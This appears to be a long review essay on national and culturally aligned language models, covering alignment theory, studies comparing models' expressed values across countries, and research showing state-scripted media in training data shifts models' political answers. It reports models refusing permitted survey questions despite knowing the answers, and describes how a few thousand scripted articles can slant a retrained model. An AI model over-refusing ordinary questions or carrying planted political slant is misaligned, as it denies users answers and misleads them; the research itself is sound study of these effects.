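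Models for communities smaller than a nation would have problems too. Few communities can afford to train a model, so most would have to adapt somebody else's. A religious community may also treat its dissenters more harshly than the state does. And if 193 national models might leave people in different countries without common facts, thousands of community models would be a greater risk, unless they all kept to the same facts.

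In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a model is only ever aligned relative to particular principals, the economists' term for those who delegate a task to an agent. The paper doesn't choose whose values a model should reflect. LaCroix argues that misalignment can come from the objective, from unequal information or from conflicts between principals. Suppose that a pensions ministry trains a chatbot to reduce complaints about its reform. If the chatbot hides the reform's faults, complaints will fall but pensions won't improve, so the objective was poor. Information is also unequal, because pensioners can't see what the chatbot leaves out. Even with a better objective and full information, the ministry may want to spend less on pensions while pensioners want to receive more.

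LaCroix also argues that "human values" shrink to almost nothing, or to abstractions such as justice, as the number of principals grows. If each of the UN's 193 members had a 99% chance of accepting a rule, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be about 14%. Countries' views aren't independent, so the real figure could be much higher. The same problem arises within countries, since a nation of 50 million people has far more principals than the UN has members.

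A model can be aligned with someone and still act wrongly, so this view of alignment isn't moral relativism, although it can sound like it. For example, a model that helps a slaveholder track down people who have escaped is well aligned with him, but helping him is still wrong. Likewise, "aligned with our nation" describes a relationship and doesn't show that the model is good, or even that most of the nation's people would endorse it.

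LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as a model serves more purposes, places and kinds of people. A national chatbot serves fewer places and kinds of people but still has to answer questions about anything. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was much easier to align because it has one narrow goal. A government might therefore do better with a tool for school enrolment than with a chatbot meant to express the nation's values. For general models, LaCroix recommends audits, public consultation and ways for people to challenge decisions. Agreeing on a fair way to choose a model's objective wouldn't be enough, because people might still be unable to check whether the model follows it.

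### What the theories permit

Berlin, Walzer, Rawls and his cosmopolitan critics weren't writing about language models, so the entries for them apply their views to a new case.

| View | Permits | Forbids | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Models that rank family and career differently | Advice beyond the common human horizon, such as cruelty to a child | Whether a nation, a community or the user does the ranking |
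| Gabriel | Local principles within global limits | Imposing one group's moral theory on everyone | Whether individuals or states choose the limits |
| Rawls | A decent people's model that favours its religion | Using a model to violate basic human rights | How much criticism a decent people may filter out |
| Cosmopolitans | National models that respect each citizen as an equal | Advice that treats some citizens as inferior | Who would enforce this |
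| Walzer | Advice steeped in local history and custom | Official lies and help for tyrants | What to do when one state contains several thick moralities |
| Queloz | Models that set out conflicting considerations | Treating a model's answer as the user's own decision | Whose judgements developers should train on |
| Peter and Devlin | Models that communities shape for particular uses | Consultation that gives people no influence | How communities would pay for them |
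| LaCroix | Models whose principals can inspect and challenge them | Claims of alignment that don't say with whom | Which principals should prevail |

None of these views supports a model that gives a false death toll. A government could argue that the lie was needed to prevent a riot, but its reason would then be an emergency rather than respect for its culture.

The clearest conflict is over unequal treatment. If a girl in Kazanistan asks whether a Christian can hold the country's highest office, a truthful model has to answer no. If the model also called the rule just, Rawls would tolerate this from a decent people, but a cosmopolitan would object that the model was teaching the girl to accept a lower status.

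Silence about the pension reform is harder to judge. Rawls doesn't require a decent people to have full freedom of speech, but he does require its rulers to listen to dissent, and citizens can't object to faults they never hear about. The judgment therefore depends largely on whether citizens can use other models. If they can, the national model is one source among several, and even a cosmopolitan could accept most of its local advice. If the government blocks the others, a cosmopolitan would reject the arrangement, but Rawls might still tolerate it if critics could reach the public in some other way.

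## Whether models from different countries express different values

Researchers have mostly used two kinds of tests to find out whether models from different countries express different values. In one, models write freely about people or situations and the researchers score the text. In the other, models fill in questionnaires designed for people. The free-text tests have found clear differences between countries' models, especially on politics. On questionnaires about personal and social values, models give much more similar answers, regardless of where their developers work.

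### Descriptions of political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest free-text test. It had 19 models from eight countries describe 3,991 politically important people. Each model did this in every one of the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) that it supports. The journal npj Artificial Intelligence has since published the study (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

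In each test, the researchers first gave a model a plain request, such as to talk about Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents on American surveillance. They then opened a new conversation, showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The first request resembles one that an ordinary user might make, whereas direct questions about a model's opinions are less natural, and the answers to them vary a lot with the wording.

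To compare models, Buyl and colleagues converted the scale to numbers from 0 to 1 and labelled each person with tags adapted from a scheme that political scientists use to classify party manifestos. For example, if four people share the tag for supporting human rights, and a model's descriptions of them are rated neutral, positive, positive and very positive, the scores are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, and the model's average for that tag is 0.75. There are 61 tags, so each model has 61 averages in each language.

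A single scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7% of the variation in these averages. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and two Arabic-oriented models, Jais and Silma, were at the far conservative end. Teuken, a small German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, stood out at the progressive end when it answered in French and Spanish.

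Both the language and the developer's country affected how favourably models assessed people. In Russian, models were relatively favourable to people who supported Russia or the Soviet Union. In Chinese, they were harsher on China's critics. Averaged by region, Western models were the most favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The gap was widest when both language and country differed. American models answering in English gave much better assessments of Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models did in Chinese. The Chinese models mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

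An American who asks a Chinese model about a Hong Kong politician in English would probably see a smaller gap than that. The regional averages also don't isolate the effect of nationality, because they partly depend on which languages each region's models support.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's Qwen favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured those associated with central planning. Relative to other Chinese models, the two also differed in whether they favoured the United States and Europe or China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues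 suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad. If so, a company's customers can affect its models' values as much as its nationality does.

One weakness of the scores is that each model judged its own text. Two models could write equally warm descriptions and get different scores because one uses "very positive" more freely. A high score may also reflect an omission, a false claim or a real difference in priorities, and the scoring doesn't distinguish between them. For example, a description that leaves out a leader's purges will seem more favourable than one that includes them.

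Buyl and colleagues think neutrality is itself a cultural and political idea, so they don't call any of the models neutral. They point out that variety among models would be healthy by the standard of the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants democracies to let opposing views compete openly. They would rather governments prevent monopolies and require openness about design than enforce neutrality, and they think their results may persuade some governments to support home-grown models. But the variety helps only people who can use models from more than one country.

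### Chinese and American models at work

*LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the free-text approach to less political subjects. It compared four Chinese and four American models on nine cultural dimensions from GLOBE, a survey of 17,370 people in 62 societies. Each model responded to 900 short scenarios, the Chinese models in Chinese and the American models in English. In one scenario, a professor can give a bonus point to each student who fills in a course evaluation, or to the whole class if enough students do. All four American models rewarded individuals, and three of the four Chinese models rewarded the class.

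A panel of four models scored the answers from 1 to 7. It included GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.0, which were also among the eight models being tested. The Chinese and American models differed significantly on seven of the nine dimensions, but on most of them by well under one point. The survey results for people, from 2004, put those gaps in perspective:

| Dimension | American models | American people | Chinese models | Chinese people |
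|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality between the sexes | 6.83 | 5.06 | 6.23 | 3.68 |
| Kindness and generosity | 6.29 | 5.53 | 5.27 | 5.32 |
| Loyalty to family and group | 4.51 | 5.77 | 5.10 | 5.09 |
| Acceptance of unequal power | 2.45 | 2.85 | 2.53 | 3.10 |

On equality between the sexes, the Chinese models differed from the American models by 0.6 points and from Chinese respondents by more than 2.5. Attitudes have changed since 2004, but probably not by enough to explain the gap with Chinese respondents. In the survey, Americans valued loyalty more than Chinese people did, but the Chinese models scored higher on it than the American ones. This difference between the models fits the stereotype of a collectivist China and an individualist America better than it fits the survey.

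Some of the smaller gaps also depend on the scoring. Karinshak and colleagues fitted a formula to a sample of human ratings. It gives almost all the weight to the two American models on the panel, GPT-4 and Claude, and subtracts 0.372 points from the score of every answer in Chinese. Without that deduction, the largest gap, on kindness, would shrink from 1.02 to about 0.65 points, and a 0.35-point gap on assertiveness would disappear. The deduction may well be right, since it brings the panel closer to human judges, but the researchers estimated it from only 144 answers.

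*AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found distinct cultural perspectives in ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot. So there is reasonable evidence that Chinese and American models differ outside politics too, though the gaps are modest and nobody yet knows how much of them comes from language alone.

### A map of values

Most questionnaire studies use the World Values Survey, and many plot the results on a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed. The map summarises a country's answers to ten questions as a point with two coordinates.

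The horizontal axis runs from "survival" to "self-expression". People in countries towards the self-expression end are more likely to trust strangers, sign petitions, accept homosexuality and care more about free speech than about rising prices. The vertical axis runs from "traditional" at the bottom to "secular-rational" at the top. People in countries near the top are less likely to consider God important, to be very proud of their nationality or to want more respect for authority.

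To draw the map, researchers average each country's answers to the ten questions and rescale them so that every question counts equally. They then use principal component analysis to find the two weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation between countries. After a further rescaling, which puts a country with exactly average answers at (0.38, −0.01), these combinations become the map's axes. To place a model among the countries, the researchers ask it the same ten questions and apply the same weights to its answers.

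*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, 2024) compared the values expressed by five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with those of people in different countries. All five models expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The study is the usual evidence for the claim that models lean Western, but it tested only one American company's models, so it couldn't show whether a Chinese or French model would express different values.

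Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models from the United States, France, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. They could place ten of them. Llama 3.1 refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, an Arabic model, refused the question on national pride. All ten fell in the self-expressive half of the map, including the four Chinese ones. Some of their positions were:

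| Model | Developer's country | Self-expression | Secular-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

A model's country of origin predicts these positions poorly. GPT-4o is about 0.8 units from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B but 3.1 units from its smaller version, and the two Qwen models in the table are almost 5 units apart.

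The models shared this lean even though Nguyen and Ahmad told each one that it was a human being answering a survey, in some versions "an average human being". A model that answered like the average of the world's countries would land near the middle of the map, at about 0.38 on the horizontal axis. Even the lowest of the ten, Google's small Gemma 2, was at 0.88, and their average was 2.97. However, all the questions were in English, so the test can't rule out that Chinese models would land elsewhere on the map if asked in Chinese.

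### How reliable the questionnaires are

A person who says on Monday that God is very important in her life will probably say much the same on Tuesday, even if the interviewer is brusque. Nguyen and Ahmad tested whether this is also true of models. For each model *m* and question *q*, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how far a set of numbers typically lies from its average. σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when it gets the same question ten times, and σ_prompt is the spread across 30 roughly equivalent versions of the instructions. The denominator, σ_culture, is the spread between the different models' average answers. If the ratio is above 1, the model's own inconsistency is greater than the typical difference between models.

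For example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked about national pride on a scale from 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud). Its repeated answers had a spread of 0.48, the same as if seven out of ten had been one number and three the next. Changing the instructions produced a spread of 0.50, about what an even split between two neighbouring answers would give. The spread between different models' average answers was 0.70. The ratio of Qwen's two spreads combined to the spread between models is (0.48 + 0.50) / 0.70 = 1.4, so a single answer from Qwen is weak evidence of how its national pride compares with that of other models.

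The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad could measure, and above 2 for 14 of them. Nationality and size didn't predict which models gave steady answers. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B exceeded it on none. But steady answers may have nothing to do with culture. GPT-4o-mini showed no variation on six questions, which could just as easily come from a fixed tendency to pick a certain number.

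The 42% probably overstates the problem. Adding the two kinds of noise assumes the worst case, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For Qwen's national pride, this reduces the combined noise from 0.98 to 0.69 and the ratio to 0.99, just under the threshold. Researchers can also average many answers, which cancels out much of the random variation. And because σ_culture is small when models agree with each other, a high ratio can mean that the models differ little.

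Tone is harder to correct for, because it can push answers in a consistent direction. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote neutral, friendly and combative versions of their instructions. The friendly ones, for instance, asked for honest thoughts, while the combative ones told the model to be direct and decisive. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units, about the distance between some countries, but hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B. On average, both the friendly and the combative versions pushed models towards the self-expressive and secular end. Repeating the questions would not show which tone brings out a model's "real" position, and the model may not have one.

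Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, that question became the least reliable of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of the acceptability of homosexuality changed under 25 of 29 other versions of the instructions.

The finding that models lean towards self-expression still holds. All ten models fell on that side, though with very different amounts of noise, and their average position was within 0.4 units of the position Tao and colleagues reported for OpenAI's models. But the noise undermines claims that a particular model is "closer to Sweden than to Canada", or that one country's models are slightly more traditional than another's. Showing that a national model has moved towards the values of its own people requires testing several tones and reporting how much the model's position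 varies.

### What national models know about home

Officials often promise that a national model will understand the country better than a foreign one. That could mean knowing facts about it, such as which holidays people celebrate, or giving answers that match its people's values. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which models recognised that countries have different values but often didn't adjust their advice to match.

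For knowledge, Chae and colleagues put together between 100 and 227 multiple-choice questions per country from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. A Korean question asks which of four festivals was not among the major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Questions about | Home model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) |
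|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Thailand | Typhoon | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| Norway | AI Sweden's Nordic model | 61.4 | 95.0 | 62.4 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the home model everywhere except China. The Thai and Nordic results are the most discouraging for national projects, because both models began as Llama 3 and scored slightly lower than it after further training on local text. The Nordic comparison is a little unfair, since a Swedish institute made the model and the questions were in Norwegian. The Thai and Nordic models are also far smaller than GPT-4o is thought to be.

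Training on Korean text evidently helped the Korean models, but not enough to make up for the leading American model's general ability. HyperClovaX answered many more Korean questions correctly than Mistral-123B (57.2%) or Qwen2-72B (55.9%), and Exaone, a small Korean model, beat every other small model in the test. In the Chinese results, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 scored exactly as well as the 72-billion-parameter version, which is odd for a test of knowledge. The questions came from a public benchmark on which Alibaba, Qwen2's developer, reports its results, so it may have prepared its models for that type of question.

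Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to rate longer answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-4o scored 5.0 for fit with Norwegian norms, and the Nordic model scored 1.8. In Korean, GPT-4o scored higher than HyperClovaX on questions about customs (4.8 to 4.3), but HyperClovaX scored higher when the models continued a Korean novel (4.7 to 4.3). With so few raters, only the larger gaps are informative. In a separate check, several smaller national models had weaker safety protections than Llama 3.

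These scores are for models from 2024, when a local label and training on local text were not enough for Korean or Thai models to match the leaders. Developers everywhere have released much better models since, so the gap may be different today.

### Whether national models match local opinion

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, warn that a model that is good at a language doesn't necessarily match the opinions of the people who speak it. Qwen is an extreme example. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, told three models to answer as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. For each kind of person, they asked a hundred times how important God was on a scale from 1 to 10, then compared the spread of answers with the World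 Values Survey.

The measure is the average distance that answers would have to move to match the survey, divided by the maximum possible distance of 9 points. If every respondent chose 1 and a model always chose 7, the score would be 6/9, or 0.67. Qwen3-4B scored 0.436 on Chinese people, the worst result in the study. About half of Chinese respondents chose 1, but the model usually answered 7 or 8 for them. Bielik, a Polish model, scored 0.173 on China, and Google's Gemma scored 0.199.

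None of the three models did best on its home population, though Slovakia stood in for Poland in Bielik's case because the survey round had no Polish data. A single question about religion is weak evidence, and Qwen3-4B is a small model, so a larger one might correctly reflect that most Chinese people aren't religious. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese developers automatically produce a model with Chinese values.

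A national model can also fit its country badly by refusing to answer questions. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They picked out 29 sensitive questions, on topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 harmless ones, on topics such as the importance of family. A model's excess refusal is its refusal rate on the sensitive questions minus its refusal rate on the harmless ones.

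Models with full post-training refused an average of 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. The gap was largest for ALLaM, the Saudi model, at 37.6 points, even though a national model might be expected to express local values on the sensitive subjects. GPT-5 had almost no gap, and its answers to the sensitive questions were the closest to those that people in the region had given in surveys.

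The causes of ALLaM's refusals aren't clear. Western developers usually train their models to handle the same sensitive subjects cautiously, so the Saudi team may have picked up this caution from common training methods. It may also have had its own reasons to avoid these subjects. The test used the version of ALLaM with 7 billion parameters, not the larger one behind HUMAIN's chatbot. GPT-5's accuracy is limited evidence of the values it expresses by default, because many of the questions asked the models to imagine being a person of a given nationality or to predict how such a person would answer.

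A model can refuse a question even when it has the relevant knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers at the moment they refused. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with a country's average, these probabilities scored 0.718 on the sensitive questions, against 0.690 for the answers that models gave openly. The gap is small, and the refused and answered questions weren't the same, but the result suggests that models sometimes refuse despite having a fairly accurate picture of local opinion. Models readily answered questions about gender equality, but they were often wrong about what people in the region think.

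Asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the match by 0.05 on average, and nearly every model did worse, including the Arabic ones. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that asking in a country's own language usually brought answers closer to its people's opinions. Zahraei and colleagues think the drop could come from either weaker language skills or weaker cultural understanding.

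### Politics and private life

These findings are consistent with each other if models differ a lot on politics and leaders but share many defaults on personal and social values. A Chinese and an American model would then describe a Hong Kong activist very differently, but give similar advice to the woman whose father can no longer live alone.

This pattern makes sense because governments care more about what a model writes about their leaders than about whether it recommends a carer, so developers have more reason to shape the political answers. Political text also varies more by country, partly because of state media. On personal matters, developers often use similar web text and training methods, and they borrow from each other. For example, the Swiss team used Alibaba's Qwen to score answers against the team's own national charter. *Faithful or evasive?*, a 2026 paper on translation by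 Chinese and American models, cites a study in which the two countries' models didn't divide neatly by nationality, and attributes the groupings more to how developers had aligned the models than to nationality.

The studies' results may instead differ because of their methods rather than their subjects. Buyl and colleagues scored free text in six languages, while Nguyen and Ahmad asked for a number or an option in English. A model's values might show when it writes a paragraph in Chinese but not when it picks a number in English. Karinshak and colleagues' results are evidence against this as a full explanation, because they used free text in both languages on mostly non-political subjects and found only modest differences. On equality between the sexes, the Chinese models were much closer to American models than to Chinese people.

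The Arabic models fit the pattern least well. In the test by Buyl and colleagues, they were relatively negative about people associated with equality, human rights and minority groups, which are social values as much as political ones. This might not carry over to advice. A model could describe a women's rights campaigner coolly and still advise someone's daughter to take a job abroad. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same Arabic, Chinese and American models for both descriptions of people and advice, in the same languages, and have people from each country judge the full answers.

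## How state media reaches models through training data

A government that controls much of what people publish in a language can influence a model without owning it, regulating it or contacting its developers, because developers collect that text along with the rest of the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, tested this in six linked studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They warn that no single study is decisive and that each result could have another, perhaps more benign, explanation.

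### Official text in an open collection

Commercial developers keep their training text secret, so Waight and colleagues examined CulturaX, an open collection based on a public archive of web pages. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with two sets of state-coordinated media, meaning news that the government scripts or selects. The first set contained about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to government scripts. The second contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

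To detect copying, they counted every run of five consecutive words in each document and compared the counts:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two documents' lists of counts, a · b is the sum of the products of matching counts, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in *a*. If two documents each contain 100 different runs, once each, and share 20 of them, the similarity is 20 / (10 × 10) = 0.2. Waight and colleagues treated 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants read pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

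About 3.1 million documents matched text from state media, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%. Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a university summary, reports that state-scripted news was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia entries. That ratio counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site and omits copies of its text on other sites. When Waight and colleagues matched Wikipedia's text the way they had matched the state's, the ratio fell to about 12.

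Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so blocking official sites would leave most of this text in a developer's training data. The others included pages on the sites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. This spread also makes a match harder to interpret, because most matching documents share only some passages with the official article, often stock phrases, and the rest of the page may have nothing to do with politics. It is also unclear from CulturaX what data OpenAI or Anthropic used.

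### Phrases completed from memory

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had seen such text, using 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn the continuation into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two. By this measure, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the phrases from other web pages.

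The models very probably saw the state phrases in training. Official language is formulaic, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen, but these endings were harder to guess than those of ordinary phrases. In CulturaX, 6% of the official openings always had the same ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The models could have seen the phrases in a foreign article that quoted a Chinese newspaper, though. Completing a slogan also doesn't show that the slogan affects a model's answers to other questions.

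### Retraining a model on scripted news

To test for such an effect, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They gave one version scripted news. A second got unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, matched to the scripted news by broad topic, year and length. A third got general Chinese web text, with documents resembling state-coordinated media removed. They then trained every version on the same English examples so that it could answer questions. Finally, they asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of the base model, which had no extra Chinese text.

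After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the whole set came to no more than about 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions in ordinary pretraining. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. These are two of the answers after 64,000 examples:

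| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are its local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power lies with the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system |
| Unscripted news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, under strict government supervision |

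The difference between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result. Both sets were in Chinese, covered similar topics and came from state-controlled outlets, so language alone can't explain the difference. The answers on elections also suggest that general web text isn't a neutral baseline, since China doesn't have competing parties in the usual sense.

The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer separately, and scripted news again had the largest effect. A more serious problem is that the scripted news came after all the original pretraining, and models are usually more influenced by text that comes late in training. It might have had less effect if it had been mixed in from the start. The effect also weakened when the researchers translated the later question-answering examples into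 Chinese, so a company that does careful post-training in Chinese may be able to reduce it. A repeat with the newer Llama 3.1 gave similar results. The experiment shows that such text can influence a model, but it doesn't measure how much it has influenced ChatGPT.

Scripted news affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese, and it had some effect in English. So if commercial models learned from similar text, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

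### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in English and Chinese, then translated the answers so that both in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer was originally in Chinese, chose the more positive one in each pair. They picked the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, which is close to chance.

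With a model as the judge, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. A general tendency to be more polite in Chinese would have affected all these countries.

The pattern also held for questions that real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party on ChatGPT and Chinese question-and-answer sites. Waight and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations in their source were about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those they examined asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so a slanted answer can end up in a text whose readers don't know a model wrote it.

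These comparisons can't isolate the effect of state media. People who write in Chinese may sincerely think better of China's government than people who write in English. Whether opinions formed under censorship count as a people's own values is a separate question. English is also not a neutral standard, so a more favourable answer isn't necessarily less accurate. The retraining experiment is some evidence that scripts have an effect beyond ordinary opinion, but nobody outside the companies can retrain GPT-4o without the state's text and compare its answers.

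### Beyond China

Waight and colleagues tested whether media control has this effect in other countries too. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language, so that one government's media could dominate the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in both the national language and English. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little or were more critical in the national language, perhaps because competing newspapers publish more bad news.

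The relationship held with other measures of media freedom, and when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or, for most models, Chinese. Questions about the United States and China in the same 37 languages generally didn't produce the same pattern, so models aren't just more positive about everything in Turkmen or Vietnamese. But unfree countries also differ from free ones in wealth and in how much text they put online, and a correlation can't rule out every such cause. The sample also includes no Arab countries, because many states share Arabic.

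Waight and colleagues conclude that state media control best explains all six results together. That seems right, because sincere national pride could explain the gaps between languages, but not why scripted news changed Llama more than other Chinese news did.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by publication the companies had largely retired the models it tested. The researchers therefore ran the tests again, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. GPT-5.5 still gave more favourable answers about countries with less press freedom when asked in those countries' own languages. In the team's *Model Audit*, all nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

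DeepSeek V4 Pro had one of the smaller gaps, with its Chinese answer the more favourable one only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly pro-government. For instance, they describe China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing one model's answers across languages doesn't detect this, so *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer.

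The new tests exclude questions that a model refused in either language, which removed 22.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's and 23.8% of Gemini's, so answers to the most sensitive questions may be missing. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer models also completed more of the state phrases from memory. However, the researchers had changed the test by telling the models to continue the text without comment and allowing longer replies, which may explain part of the increase.

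### American models and national models

A country that uses an American model instead of building its own therefore doesn't avoid state propaganda. OpenAI promises that localisation won't change the balance of facts in ChatGPT, but the balance may shift when a user switches from English to Chinese, even without localisation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Claude scored 94% for political even-handedness on Anthropic's own test. A single score like that can hide a difference between languages unless the company tests and reports each one separately.

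The influence is still much weaker than in a Chinese model. Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions. Training text may not be the only reason, because Chinese developers must also follow government rules on what their models may say.

It is less clear whether governments are doing this on purpose. The researchers report in Good Authority no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but they expect governments to try. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, thinks they already do. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes her view that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. The effect can occur without a government intending it, but a government that knew about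 it could publish more free text, in more places, with the same phrases.

The retraining experiment suggests that a small amount of text may be enough to change a national model's politics. A ministry that downloaded an open-weight model could assemble 6,400 scripted articles in an afternoon. By contrast, when Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama on different countries' survey responses, its personal values changed only modestly. The two experiments used different measures, so they don't prove that politics is easier to change than personal values, but they fit the finding that models differ more over leaders than over family life. A team can also change a model's politics by accident, when it adds local web pages to improve the model's grammar and the pages include a lot of state news.

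### State media's share of each language

How likely such an accident is depends on the language. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched open training collections for the websites of state outlets. The result, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. It includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so the share that comes from controlled outlets matters as much as the total:

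| Language | State media's share of web pages | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |

About 4.4% of Arabic pages come from state-controlled outlets, which matters for projects such as Fanar and ALLaM. ALLaM's heavy use of text translated from English probably reduced the share of Arab state media in its training data, although it looked like a weakness in a national model.

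State media make up 1.0% of Russian pages and 0.2% of Chinese ones, because those languages have so much other text. The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues looked for the state's wording anywhere. Of the matches Waight and colleagues found, 12% were on known government or news sites, and these also make up about 0.2% of the Chinese collection. So the shares in the table may greatly understate how far official text has spread.

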